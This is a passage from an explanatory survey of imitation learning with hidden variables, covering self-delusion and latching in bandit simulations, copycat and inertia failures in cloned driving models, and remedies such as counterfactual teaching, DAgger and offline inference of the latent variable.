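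The better the expert, the more reliable the feedback must be for the imitator to recover. With an expert who errs one time in ten, r is 36, and the imitator recovers only if the feedback is wrong less than once in 37 rounds. With an expert who errs one time in a hundred, the limit is once in 397. The feedback must also be more reliable when there are more arms. With fifty arms and the original error rate of 0.4, r is 73.5, so feedback that is wrong in 2 per cent of rounds is too unreliable.

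### The sharp boundary in simulation

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, simulated this type of bandit with five arms over a grid of values for e and d. They compared two learners that both computed their beliefs by Bayes' rule from the true probabilities and differed only in whether the calculation included the factor P(a | θ). They ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps and checked whether each learner was still making more mistakes than the expert at the end.

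The learner that left the factor out matched the expert at every value of d except 0.5, where the feedback carried no information. The learner that included it matched the expert in one region of the grid and failed in another, and the boundary was so sharp that a small change in either number could reverse the outcome. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random in the first step and repeated it indefinitely, which Swamy and colleagues call latching. In the setting they plot in detail, its success rate after 2,000 steps was still about one in five.

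The condition r > s predicts a sharp boundary, because even the tiny average changes near the threshold accumulate. A change of 0.01 in the log-odds per round adds up to 20 over 2,000 rounds, which multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. A change of −0.01 divides them by the same factor.

Swamy and colleagues also found that a less accurate expert let the conditional learner succeed over a wider range of feedback errors. They attribute this to an erratic expert producing histories more like a beginner's, which makes the learner's histories less unusual by comparison. The condition implies the same trend. With five arms, the threshold for d rises from 0.03 at e = 0.1 to 0.14 at e = 0.4 and 0.27 at e = 0.6. The exact boundaries aren't comparable, because Swamy and colleagues added exploration noise. With probability e, their learner played an arm other than the one it had chosen, which gave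 it extra chances to discover its mistake.

### Latching in driving models, 2006 to 2019

Engineers who trained vehicles on human driving faced the same kind of repetition much earlier. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2006), LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a neural network to steer a 50-centimetre truck around obstacles, using 95,000 pairs of camera images labelled with a human driver's steering angle. The network received one pair of images at a time. Several successive images would have made nearby obstacles easier to detect, but the team decided against them because they would also have made the truck's current rate of turn easy to work out. Steering changes slowly, so that rate is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle. The team expected a network with access to it to keep turning at the same rate, and so the robot "would simply turn in circles".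 They did not report testing this.

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a similar problem at Waymo, a self-driving car company. The network learned from 30 million examples taken from about 60 days of human driving, and one of its inputs was a trail of the car's recent positions. A network trained this way can end up stopping at stop signs only when the trail already shows the car slowing down. The trail always shows this in the recordings, because the human driver has begun to brake. When the network drives, the trail shows the network's own driving, so nothing starts the braking and the car never stops. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues deleted the past positions from half of the training examples.

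Wang and co-workers measured the effect in one case by training two networks of identical design to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with the car's past path as an input and one without. The network with the history predicted held-out human driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove only 54 per cent as far as the other network, had about twice as many collisions and needed more than twice as many interventions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reproduces these figures.

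Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of this problem in which the car stays stopped. A car stopped at a red light in one recorded frame is nearly always still stopped in the next, so their networks learned to connect low speed with not accelerating. Once the car had stopped, it had difficulty starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and counted it in any episode where the car failed to reach its goal in time and had stood still without using the throttle for at least the last eight seconds. They trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving, and the share of episodes that failed this way rose with the amount of data.

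### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and co-workers, 2020) calls the general pattern the "copycat problem". It gives the example of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. The recorded actions are a run of "brake" followed by a run of "throttle". A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every action correctly except the one at the step where the light changes. Its training error, as usually measured, is almost zero, but in use it would wait at the light forever.

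They expect the problem when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the model can recover the previous action from its inputs. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that imitators commonly learn to reconstruct past actions from a series of observations, so the second condition can hold even if nobody supplies those actions.

Wen and colleagues looked for the problem in six simulated robots. They trained policies by behaviour cloning on the two most recent observations, then trained a second network to predict each action from the nine before it. If the clones copied themselves, their actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were for all six robots. The prediction error was about three times smaller than the expert's for the clone of a running "half-cheetah" and nearly forty times smaller for the clone of a humanoid. Some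 half-cheetah clones never started to move. Across the six tasks, the clones that were most predictable relative to their experts tended to earn the least reward. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a robot that has fallen over and lies still is also easy to predict.

### What unlimited data would cure

Many researchers treat these phenomena as one. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), for example, gives "latching" as another name for causal confusion and discusses delusions under the same heading. The symptoms are alike. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) identifies the copycat problem by low error on training and validation data but poor performance in use. The conditional policy in the bandit has the same symptom, because no other use of the visible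 history predicts the expert's next pull better. To tell the causes apart, we can imagine that the engineer has unlimited recordings that cover every possible history, and a model that predicts them perfectly.

Ordinary covariate shift would then do no harm. Covariate shift means that a model's inputs in use are distributed differently from those in its training data, while the right answer to any given input stays the same. A cloned driver that drifts towards the kerb drives badly there because the recordings contain few examples of cars near the kerb. With enough examples, the model would learn how the expert recovers. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the failures of policies that take past actions as input are another case of covariate shift, made worse because the model's decisions feed back into its inputs.

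Causal confusion among observed features would also disappear. In the standard example, from de Haan and colleagues, the camera view includes both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can reach a low training error by braking when the light is on, but then it never begins to brake when it drives. The camera also shows the pedestrian who made the expert brake. In some recorded moments, the pedestrian is visible and the light is still off, and a perfect predictor would brake then. The network that relies on the light gets those moments wrong, but they are too rare to affect its training much.

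De Haan and colleagues tested how much data this takes in practice by adding the expert's previous action to the observations in several simple control tasks and video games. Without this addition, the clones approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, which indicates that the original observations contained the information they needed. With it, the clones needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never caught up. More data therefore fixes the problem only if it includes the rare situations in which the misleading feature and the real cause predict different actions. The inertia problem got worse with more hours of driving, which Codevilla and colleagues attribute to recordings that grew in length faster than in variety.

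The delusion in the bandit persists even with unlimited data and exact probabilities. The expert sometimes pulls each arm, and any arm may or may not pay out, so a large enough set of recordings contains every finite history many times. The learners that Swamy and colleagues simulated had the exact probabilities and needed no recordings, yet the conditional learner still latched onto its first guess. Ortega and colleagues contrast this with the errors of extrapolation that occur when a learner reaches unfamiliar situations. Methods that correct the learner in the situations it reaches by itself were meant for those errors, and their advantage there fades as the model's predictions become exact. If a latent variable influences the expert, the learner needs such corrections even then.

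The model repeats its first guess because the right answer to the same input depends on who produced that input. Arm 3 is the best arm in one third of the expert's recordings that begin with a pull of arm 3 and no payout. When the imitator makes that first pull and gets the same result, arm 3 is the best arm in one thirteenth of the episodes.

By the definition above, this is not covariate shift, although Swamy and colleagues also use that term for the effect of a missing variable. The two descriptions are compatible because they count different things as the input. If the input includes θ, the expert's response to each input is fixed, and only the frequency of each combination of θ and history changes. The imitator cannot see θ, however, so for the imitator the correct response to a given history has changed.

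In most of the driving examples, it is hard to say how much of the latching is delusion. The stop sign and the traffic light are visible to the network, so those two examples point to causal confusion. In the experiments of Codevilla and colleagues, both causes could have contributed. Their expert was a program with access to the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians, while the imitator had only a single camera image, its own speed and a navigation command. Giving the imitator the same positions would test for a delusion. A delusion about where the other cars are would vanish, whereas a network that had learned to associate low speed with staying put might still fail to start.

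## Training with an expert who can be asked

The Bayesian control rule prevents delusions by leaving the factor P(a | θ) out of a calculation. A trained network has no separate factor to leave out, because it takes the history as input and returns probabilities for the next symbol, and whatever it has learned about θ is spread through its parameters. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training so that the network learns the interventional probabilities. Their method needs an expert who knows θ and can answer questions while the learner acts.

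### Letting the learner act before the expert answers

The designer supplies a prior over θ, an environment for each θ, and the expert. The learner is a network with a memory of the episode so far. It trains on many tasks. Its parameters then stay fixed, and it adapts to a new task only through its memory. Researchers call this meta-learning.

Each episode begins with a random draw of θ. The expert and the environment receive it, and the learner does not. Every round then has five steps:

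1. From the history h, the learner computes a probability π(a | h) for each action the expert might take next.
2. The learner draws its own action a from these probabilities.
3. The expert names the action ā that it would take in this situation, and the learner incurs a loss of −log π(ā | h).
4. The training program discards ā and enters a into the history.
5. The learner predicts how the environment will respond to a. The environment produces the observation o, and the learner incurs a loss of −log of the probability it gave to o.

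Ortega and colleagues call the scoring in step 3 counterfactual teaching, because the expert says what it would have done and the episode then continues from the learner's own action, which may be different. The loss depends only on the probability the learner gave the expert's choice. If that probability was 0.7, the loss is −log 0.7 whichever action the learner took.

Step 5 is factual teaching, which compares a prediction with what actually came next. This is the usual way to train a sequence model. Behaviour cloning applies it to actions too, scoring the prediction against the recorded action and then continuing from that action.

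In step 2, Ortega and colleagues block any gradient from passing through the draw of the learner's action. Training uses the gradient to change each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the parameters also influence which action the learner draws. Without the block, the network could lower its average loss by choosing actions that lead to situations where the expert is easy to predict, and π(a | h) might no longer settle on the expert's probabilities.

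The five-armed bandit shows the effect of the change in training. Suppose the first pull is on arm 3 and wins nothing. We can compare 10,000 recordings in which the expert made that pull with 10,000 training episodes in which the learner made it.

| Who pulled arm 3 first | Arm 3 is best and paid nothing | Another arm is best and arm 3 paid nothing | Expert chooses arm 3 next | Share of these histories |
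|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 0.27 |
| Learner | 500 | 6,000 | 900 | 0.14 |

The expert pulls the best arm first in 6,000 of the 10,000 recordings, while the learner does so in only 2,000 episodes. A network that fits the first row gives arm 3 a probability of 0.27 after this history, and a network that fits the second gives it 0.14. These are the probabilities under the conditional and the interventional policy, respectively, but the networks get them by counting the expert's choices, without needing a causal graph or an explicit posterior over θ.

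The resulting network predicts correctly only for histories in which it chose the actions. If it watched the expert open one of the two boxes, it would still give the prize a probability of 1/2, because nobody who opened a box during its training knew where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues advise treating a symbol x and its intervened version do(x) as different symbols. A history of three binary symbols then has 4³ = 64 possible forms instead of 2³ = 8, and a network that must handle all of them needs the right kind of teaching for each.

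### Why the minimum of the loss is the interventional policy

The proof follows from how often each history occurs together with each θ during training. An episode with latent variable θ reaches the history a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ with probability

P(θ) × π(a₁) × P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁, o₁) × P(o₂ | θ, a₁, o₁, a₂)

The learner drew both actions without access to θ, so the two factors with π are the same for every θ. If we collect all the episodes that reach this history and ask what share of them has a particular θ, those factors cancel. The share is proportional to

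P(θ) × P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × P(o₂ | θ, a₁, o₁, a₂)

which is the posterior that the Bayesian control rule uses, P(θ | do(a₁), o₁, do(a₂), o₂). In behaviour cloning, the factors P(a₁ | θ) and P(a₂ | θ, a₁, o₁) stand where the learner's factors stand here, and they do not cancel.

Now the expert answers. Across the episodes with this history h, the answer ā comes up with frequency

q(ā) = Σ_θ P(ā | θ, h) × P(θ | do(a₁), o₁, do(a₂), o₂)

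and the learner's average loss is −Σ_ā q(ā) log π(ā | h). This quantity is the cross-entropy between q and π, and it is smallest when π(ā | h) = q(ā). The right-hand side of the formula for q is the Bayesian control rule, so the best prediction is the expert's action given do(past actions) and past observations. The same argument applied to step 5 shows that the learner's predictions of observations also converge to interventional ones.

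The target for each history does not depend on π, so it stays the same while the learner changes. The proof assumes finitely many possible actions and observations, and a network that can represent the best solution. It does not cover histories that never come up in training. The expert must be able to answer in situations that its own actions would never have led to. Ortega and colleagues support the scheme with this proof rather than a trained network, so the experimental evidence comes from related algorithms.

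### DAgger and FORWARD

A decade earlier, robotics researchers were already asking experts what to do in situations the learner had reached, but for a different reason. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) wanted to stop small mistakes from accumulating. A cloned policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make up to about T²ε mistakes over T steps, because each error can lead to more.

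One of their remedies, FORWARD, trains a separate policy for each time step. The first policy learns what the expert does at the start. The engineer then runs it for one step, asks the expert what to do in the resulting situations, trains a second policy on the answers, and continues until the end of the episode. Each policy trains on exactly the situations it will meet. But an episode of T steps needs T policies, trained one after another, which is impractical if T is large or has no fixed value.

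*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) replaced this with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which trains a single policy. It starts from ordinary demonstrations. In each round, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the engineer retrains the policy on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the engineer keeps the version that does best in validation.

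DAgger's bound on the extra cost grows with uTε instead of T²ε, apart from a constant. Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the bound falls from 10 to 0.2. If the expert cannot recover from a mistake without adding much to the total cost, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

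Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert who supplied the correct steering for each image. Policies trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track even with more laps, since the laps were so similar. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from further away, so the recordings didn't show how to get free. DAgger's player also got stuck at first, but it received labels for those situations and learned to get out.

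The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program with access to the game's full internal state, while the learner saw only features of the screen and its own last few actions. The clone's failures could therefore have come partly from information it couldn't see, although Ross and colleagues attribute them only to situations missing from its training data.

Swamy and colleagues point out that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to FORWARD when the expert's answers are scored by log-loss. Many robotics versions of DAgger instead use squared error, which is smallest at the average of the expert's answers. If the expert would pass an obstacle on the left for one value of θ and on the right for another, the average may lead straight into it.

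Another difference from counterfactual teaching is that DAgger keeps old data. Labels collected under earlier versions of the learner do no harm, because the proof gives the same target for a history whichever version produced it. In the expert's own demonstrations, however, θ influenced the actions, so their labels pull the policy towards the conditional one. Ross and colleagues also let the expert take some actions in later rounds, which has the same effect. They require the expert's average share of control to go to zero as the rounds continue, so the distortion fades. If one episode in ten came from the expert, the probability of a second pull of arm 3 in the bandit example would be 0.148 instead of 0.138.

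When nothing is hidden, the case for asking the expert has weakened since 2010. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that behaviour cloning with log-loss can avoid the growth with T if the total reward has a fixed scale, and that interactive methods cannot improve on it without further assumptions about the policies. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) finds that interaction has an advantage when the expert's labels are counted by individual situation instead of by whole episode, and the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss of reward. These results concern how much data a learner needs, so they do not remove the reason for counterfactual teaching when θ is hidden.

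### How early mistakes affect the long run

A single error rate ε is too coarse for a learner that lacks θ, because the learner cannot match the expert in the first few steps but may do so later, once it has inferred θ from its observations. Swamy and colleagues therefore let the error depend on the time step t. In their setting, θ is drawn at random at the start of each episode and then stays fixed. They study the average imitation gap, which is the expert's average reward per step minus the learner's, as episodes become very long.

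They compare on-policy training, which uses situations that the learner's own actions produce, with off-policy training, which uses situations recorded from someone else. DAgger is mainly on-policy and behaviour cloning is off-policy. Let ε_on(t) measure how far the learner's choices at step t depart from the expert's in the learner's own histories, and let ε_off(t) measure the same thing in the expert's histories. The bounds on the long-run gap are then:

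- on-policy: H × (the value that ε_on(t) eventually stays at or below)
- off-policy: ε_off(1) + ε_off(2) + ε_off(3) + …

H serves as u, which limits how much reward one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. The off-policy sum also contains a term for how poorly the visible history substitutes for θ at each step.

The two bounds differ because of who acts after a mistake. To derive the on-policy bound, Swamy and colleagues split the total gap into single departures from the expert, each followed by the expert's play. A departure at step t adds at most H × ε_on(t) to the gap, so the average over T steps is at most (H/T) × Σ ε_on(t), and the effect of early errors vanishes as T grows. In the off-policy bound, the learner keeps acting after its mistake and may never recover. A single departure can then add as much as T to the gap, so dividing by T still leaves the whole sum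 of errors.

Suppose the error is 0.5 in each of the first ten steps and zero afterwards, with H = 5 and T = 1,000. The on-policy bound is 5 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.025. The off-policy bound is 5, which is uninformative because rewards between −1 and 1 already limit the gap to 2.

A loose bound does not prove that the learner fails, so Swamy and colleagues give an example in which it does. The learner walks along a cliff and falls off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), after which it earns nothing. The error goes to zero, but its sum grows without limit. They calculate that the gap grows without limit too, which is impossible with bounded rewards, because they overlook that the learner can only fall once. The learner still fails when this is corrected. The chance of still being on the cliff after t steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1), so after 999 steps it is one in a thousand, and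 the learner loses nearly all the reward.

However, the expert in this example could not climb back up either, so H is as large as the episode length and the on-policy bound does not help. The example also has no latent variable, so it shows that early errors can be ruinous, but not that a delusion causes them. The bandit simulations are better evidence for that.

The on-policy bound is useful under two conditions. One is identifiability, which requires that some function of the visible history eventually evaluates each action almost as well as a function that also receives θ. In the bandit, the share of successful pulls on each arm is enough for this, unless the feedback is wrong half the time. The highway example of Zhang and colleagues does not meet the condition, because the tail light changes at every step and the driver cannot infer its next state from the history.

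Recoverability requires that H stay small compared with the length of the episode. The bandit meets this condition because a bad pull loses only one round's reward, but the cliff does not, because a fall loses all the reward that remains. If both conditions hold and the learner's class of policies contains one whose error goes to zero, on-policy training can match the expert's average reward in the long run.

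Identifiability is a demanding condition because it must hold whichever policy the learner follows. A learner that pulled only arm 3 would learn nothing about the other four. In their proof for the bandit, Swamy and colleagues meet the condition by including exploration noise, as in their simulations, so the theorem assumes some exploration.

### Running at a hidden speed

Swamy and colleagues also trained neural networks to control two simulated robots, a HalfCheetah and an Ant. In each episode, the reward was highest when the robot ran at a target velocity, with a small deduction for effort. The expert knew the target. The HalfCheetah learner saw only whether it was currently running above or below the target, and the Ant learner got no information about the target until it was revealed at step 200. The HalfCheetah expert scored 560 and the Ant expert scored 300.

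The team trained each learner by behaviour cloning and by DAgger, once with only the current state as input and once with the last five states and four actions. Behaviour cloning used 25 expert episodes. DAgger began with the same 25 and added nine rounds in which the learner acted and the expert labelled the resulting states. Both methods used about the same amount of computation.

History lowered the average score of behaviour cloning on both robots, even though it should help a learner work out the target. DAgger showed no such sharp decline. Late in an episode, the DAgger learner with history also predicted the expert's actions better than the one without. When the Ant's target appeared at step 200, the prediction error fell for every method, but especially for DAgger.

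This agrees with the theory, and a delusion could plausibly arise here. An expert HalfCheetah runs close to its target speed, so in the recordings its current speed is strong evidence of the target. A clone that runs at the wrong speed could mistake that speed for the target, even while the indicator shows a different one.

But the experiment leaves other explanations open. The history included past actions, so the clones could also have had the copycat problem, which can occur without a hidden target. DAgger also had far more labelled data. For the HalfCheetah, it used 180 episodes in addition to the 25 that both methods used. The results come from only four runs of each method. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a study of robots that retrieve partly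 hidden objects, does this to isolate the benefit of training on the learner's own situations.

### The cost of an expert during training

In a simulator, the expert can be a program, which can answer any number of questions. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, called privileged expert distillation. Engineers first use reinforcement learning to train an expert with access to the simulator's full state, the privileged information. They then use an algorithm such as DAgger to train a student that sees only what the real robot would see. Engineers have used this method successfully for autonomous driving and legged robots.

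At best, the student can average the expert's policies over its own uncertainty. Song and colleagues analyse a student that draws a state from its current belief and acts as the expert would in that state, which is again Thompson sampling. This works well if the observations nearly determine the state, but fails if the student first needs to find something out. Suppose the student could pay a small fee to look inside a box before opening it. An expert who already knows which box holds the prize never pays the fee, so its answers never show the student how to resolve its uncertainty by looking. The student keeps opening boxes at random, even though it has no delusion.

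Randomness in the environment makes the student's uncertainty harder to remove. Song and colleagues trained simulated walkers, dogs and humanoids on the last three observations and added increasing amounts of noise to the motors. As the noise grew, distillation did worse relative to reinforcement learning without privileged information. The expert that performed best was not always the best one to learn from, and training the expert with extra motor noise could improve the student.

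When the expert is human, the main obstacle is the number of questions. If the HalfCheetah episodes in DAgger's nine rounds each ran for 1,000 steps, the expert had to label 180,000 situations. A person who gave five answers a second, the rate at which the kart's controller updated its steering, would need ten hours without a break. The learner also has to act while it is still incompetent, which is risky with a real car. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that continual access to the expert may not be feasible in many settings.

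Some on-policy methods don't need the expert's answers. They let the learner act and reward it for behavior that resembles the recordings, and Swamy and colleagues prove a similar long-run bound for them. These methods need a great deal of trial and error, which again requires a simulator or a robot that can fail safely. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* describes the existing on-policy ways to learn the interventional policy as needing an interactive demonstrator, an interactive simulator, or both. Vuorio and colleagues show that without either, the recordings determine the interventional policy only under further assumptions.

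## Training from recordings alone

Engineers often have only a fixed set of demonstrations, with no expert to answer questions and no record of θ. Behaviour cloning can still predict the expert, but it produces the conditional policy. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning the interventional policy from such data as an open problem. The difficulty begins at the first step where the learner's action differs from the recorded one.

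### Where a recording stops

Suppose the engineer tries counterfactual teaching with a recording of an expert playing the five-armed bandit. The expert pulls arm 1 first, so the engineer can score the learner's first prediction against that pull. The learner then draws its own action, arm 3. The recording contains the reward from arm 1 and the expert's next action, but not the reward arm 3 would have given in that episode or what the expert would have done next.

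The engineer could switch to another recording that begins with arm 3, but that recording may have a different θ. Arm 3 is the best arm in 6,000 of 10,000 recordings that begin with it, but in 2,000 of 10,000 episodes in which the learner pulls it first. Training on the switched recordings would therefore give the learner the same probabilities as behaviour cloning.

Reweighting the recordings would correct the proportions, but the weights depend on θ, which the recordings leave out. If the engineer knew θ, each recording would count 1/P(a | θ) times. The 6,000 recordings where arm 3 is best would become 6,000/0.6 = 10,000, and the other 4,000 would become 4,000/0.1 = 40,000. Arm 3 would then be best in a fifth of the weighted total, as it should be.

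### Why more recordings do not help

Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem remains even if the data contain every possible sequence of actions and observations. A version of the two-box example shows why. Suppose each recording consists of a single choice, and the expert opens each box half the time and finds a prize 90 per cent of the time in either box. At least two explanations are consistent with these recordings.

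| Explanation | How the expert chooses | Expert finds a prize | Imitator choosing at random finds a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one box holds a prize | Knows which one and opens it 90 per cent of the time | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Each box holds a prize with probability 0.9, independently of the other | Tosses a coin | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each combination of box and contents has the same frequency under both explanations, so no number of these recordings could distinguish them. An imitator could delude itself only under the first explanation, in which the expert's choice is evidence about the boxes.

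Testing on held-out recordings doesn't help either, because the conditional policy predicts them better than the interventional policy does.

Causal assumptions can sometimes establish whether imitating recordings will work. Zhang and colleagues show that for a single decision, copying the expert's action probabilities is enough if the variables available to the imitator block every back-door path from the action to the outcome. Otherwise, the causal diagram may guarantee nothing. Their proof constructs a model that fits the diagram but makes the outcome a coin toss, whatever the imitator observes and does. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the question to several decisions in a row. It gives an algorithm that determines from the diagram whether imitation is possible and, if so, finds a policy for each action. One of its examples is a driver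 who hears car horns that the video recordings do not capture. In the bandit, no recorded variable blocks the path through θ, so this approach does not help.

### What long recordings reveal

Longer recordings can distinguish the two explanations of the boxes. Suppose each recording covers many rounds and somebody refills the boxes after each round. If the same box always holds a prize and the other always holds a frog, the expert opens the prize box in about 90 per cent of the rounds and the frog box in the rest. If each box independently receives a prize with probability 0.9 in every round, the expert opens both equally often and finds prizes equally often in both.

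Vuorio and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that θ stays fixed throughout each recording, and that the next state depends only on the current state, the action and θ. The expert's action depends only on the current state and θ. They also assume recurrence, which means that every combination of state and action comes up infinitely often in every recording. Given infinitely many recordings of infinite length, the engineer can then proceed as follows:

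1. For each recording i, count how often each state follows each combination of state and action. This gives the transition probabilities p̂ᵢ(s′ | s, a).
2. Count how often the expert takes each action in each state of that recording. This gives the expert's policy π̂ᵢ(a | s).
3. When the imitator acts, weight each recording by how well its transition probabilities predict what the imitator has observed. The weight wᵢ is proportional to p̂ᵢ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × p̂ᵢ(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …, and the weights add up to 1.
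4. Choose the next action with probability Σᵢ wᵢ π̂ᵢ(a | s).

In the proof, recurrence makes the counts in each recording converge to the true probabilities for that recording's θ, even though the value of θ is unknown. Each θ occurs among the recordings with frequency P(θ), so averaging over recordings is the same as averaging over θ. Because the weights contain no action probabilities, the result is the interventional policy.

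In the bandit, a fifth of the recordings favour each arm. If the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, each recording that favours arm 3 gets weight 0.25 and each of the others gets 0.75. After normalisation, the recordings that favour arm 3 have a total weight of 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13, which is the correct belief. The engineer can leave out the factor P(a | θ) because they have separated the expert's behaviour from the environment's response within each recording.

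Recurrence is a strong assumption. It rules out anything irreversible, such as a crash that ends the drive. It also rules out a deterministic expert, who takes only one action in each state for a given θ. If the expert always opens the right box, a recording in which box 1 holds the prize doesn't show what happens when someone opens box 2. This is a problem because Vuorio and colleagues expect the largest delusions when the expert is deterministic and the environment is noisy. They note that without recurrence, one can in general only approximate the transition probabilities from the combinations that the recordings contain.

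The assumption that θ stays fixed is also restrictive. A car, for example, passes through many stretches of road, each with its own hidden conditions.

### Learning θ from the imitator's own exploration

The practical algorithm relaxes the recurrence requirement by letting the imitator act in the environment during training. It needs no reward and no expert to answer questions. It uses three networks. An inference model takes the history so far and outputs a distribution over θ̂, a learned code that stands in for θ. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state, the action and θ̂. A policy chooses actions from the current state and θ̂.

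Training repeats these steps:

1. The environment draws a new θ, and the imitator acts in it without seeing θ.
2. The inference and dynamics models train on the resulting history.
3. The inference model reads the expert's recordings and labels each one with a value of θ̂.
4. The policy trains on the labelled recordings by behaviour cloning, with θ̂ as an extra input.

In step 2, training maximises the following quantity at each time step, averaged over values of θ̂ drawn from the current belief:

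log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ̂) − β × D(belief at step t, belief at step t − 1)

The first term rewards values of θ̂ that help predict the next state. D is the relative entropy between successive beliefs, and β sets how strongly training discourages the belief from changing without good reason. The imitator chose the actions without access to θ, so the action probabilities are constant in the full objective and drop out. The inference model therefore learns to infer θ from how the environment responds, as the interventional policy requires.

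In step 3, the expert's actions would be legitimate evidence about θ, because the expert knew θ. But the inference model ignores the likelihoods of those actions, so the labels can only be as accurate as the evidence in the recorded states allows. If θ influences the expert but has no effect on those states, the labels can't be used to infer it.

Vuorio and colleagues also describe a version that needs no access to the environment. It first fits a model of both the dynamics and the expert to the recordings, using an inference model that counts the expert's actions as evidence. It then generates artificial histories from the learned dynamics, with actions chosen without access to θ̂, and trains a second inference model on these histories for the imitator to use. They say this is a harder learning problem in practice and report no results for it.

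### Tests on a bandit and three control tasks

They first tested the algorithm on the bandit from Ortega and colleagues, with episodes of 100 rounds and ten training runs for each method. They generated new expert data for every update so that the learners could not overfit a small set of recordings. Behaviour cloning with a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, closely matched the exact conditional policy and performed much worse than the expert when it chose the arms itself. The new algorithm closely matched the exact interventional policy, but it needed exploration data and more training.

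They then modified three simulated control tasks so that the expert knew something the imitator didn't.

| Task | What only the expert knows | Evidence available to the imitator | Added randomness | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, landing a spacecraft | Whether the controls for the left and right engines are swapped | How the craft responds | A random action replaces the chosen one 15 per cent of the time | 500 |
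| HalfCheetah, running at a target speed | The target speed | A signal for "too fast" or "too slow" | The signal is random 20 per cent of the time | 1,000 |
| Ant, running to a goal | The goal's position | Its approximate direction and distance | Gaussian noise of scale 0.1 on both | 200 |

All methods had unlimited expert data, and each was trained five or six times. The baselines were behaviour cloning with a recurrent network, DAgger, and GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning). GAIL trains a second network to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the learner when that is hard to do. An "oracle" clone that received θ showed how well imitation could work when nothing was hidden from the learner.

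Ordinary behaviour cloning did much worse than the oracle in all three tasks, while DAgger quickly approached the oracle's performance. The new algorithm matched DAgger in two tasks and came close in the third, Ant, where the imitator may set off the wrong way because a single noisy reading cannot show which way the goal lies. DAgger has an advantage there because its expert also demonstrates how to recover. GAIL did better than behaviour cloning on LunarLander but worse on the other two tasks, although it received four times as much data per update. It also failed on the bandit, because a deterministic policy can always maximise the reward GAIL learns, whereas the expert there sometimes acts at random. Vuorio and colleagues report the returns in the control tasks as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

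These tests are better evidence of delusion than the earlier HalfCheetah experiment by Swamy and colleagues because they use unlimited data. When Vuorio and colleagues ran that task with a reliable signal, behaviour cloning did as well as DAgger. They suggest that the earlier clones may have failed because they had too few recordings. Cloning did worse than DAgger once the signal was sometimes wrong, which made the expert's actions more informative than the environment. This fits the pattern in the bandit.

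In the control tasks, a modified algorithm trained the policy on the guess about θ available at each step, which worked better than training it on the label inferred from the whole recording. In theory, this change could bring the delusion back. Even if the inference model produced the correct belief after a failed first pull of arm 3, a policy trained to predict the expert's next action from that belief would learn the frequencies in the expert's recordings. It would pull arm 3 again with probability 0.27, as the conditional policy does, instead of 0.14. The good results suggest that this effect was small in the control tasks, perhaps because the imitator could identify θ early in the episode.

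### Is interaction necessary?

Swamy and colleagues write that interaction with the environment is "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent latching, which seems to contradict the offline theorem. But their proof supports a narrower claim because it relies on the cliff example, which violates recurrence. The theorem of Vuorio and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to that example.

The two results also concern different ways of using recordings. The off-policy learner in the first treats its own past actions as the expert's. The method in the second estimates the dynamics and the expert's policy separately, then infers θ from the dynamics alone. Swamy and colleagues say that computing the correct belief requires interaction, but their formula for it contains only the prior and the environment's transition probabilities. Under recurrence, a learner can estimate both from long recordings.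 Their bandit satisfies recurrence if the expert pulls each arm at least some of the time, so unlimited recordings of it would be enough to learn the interventional policy offline.

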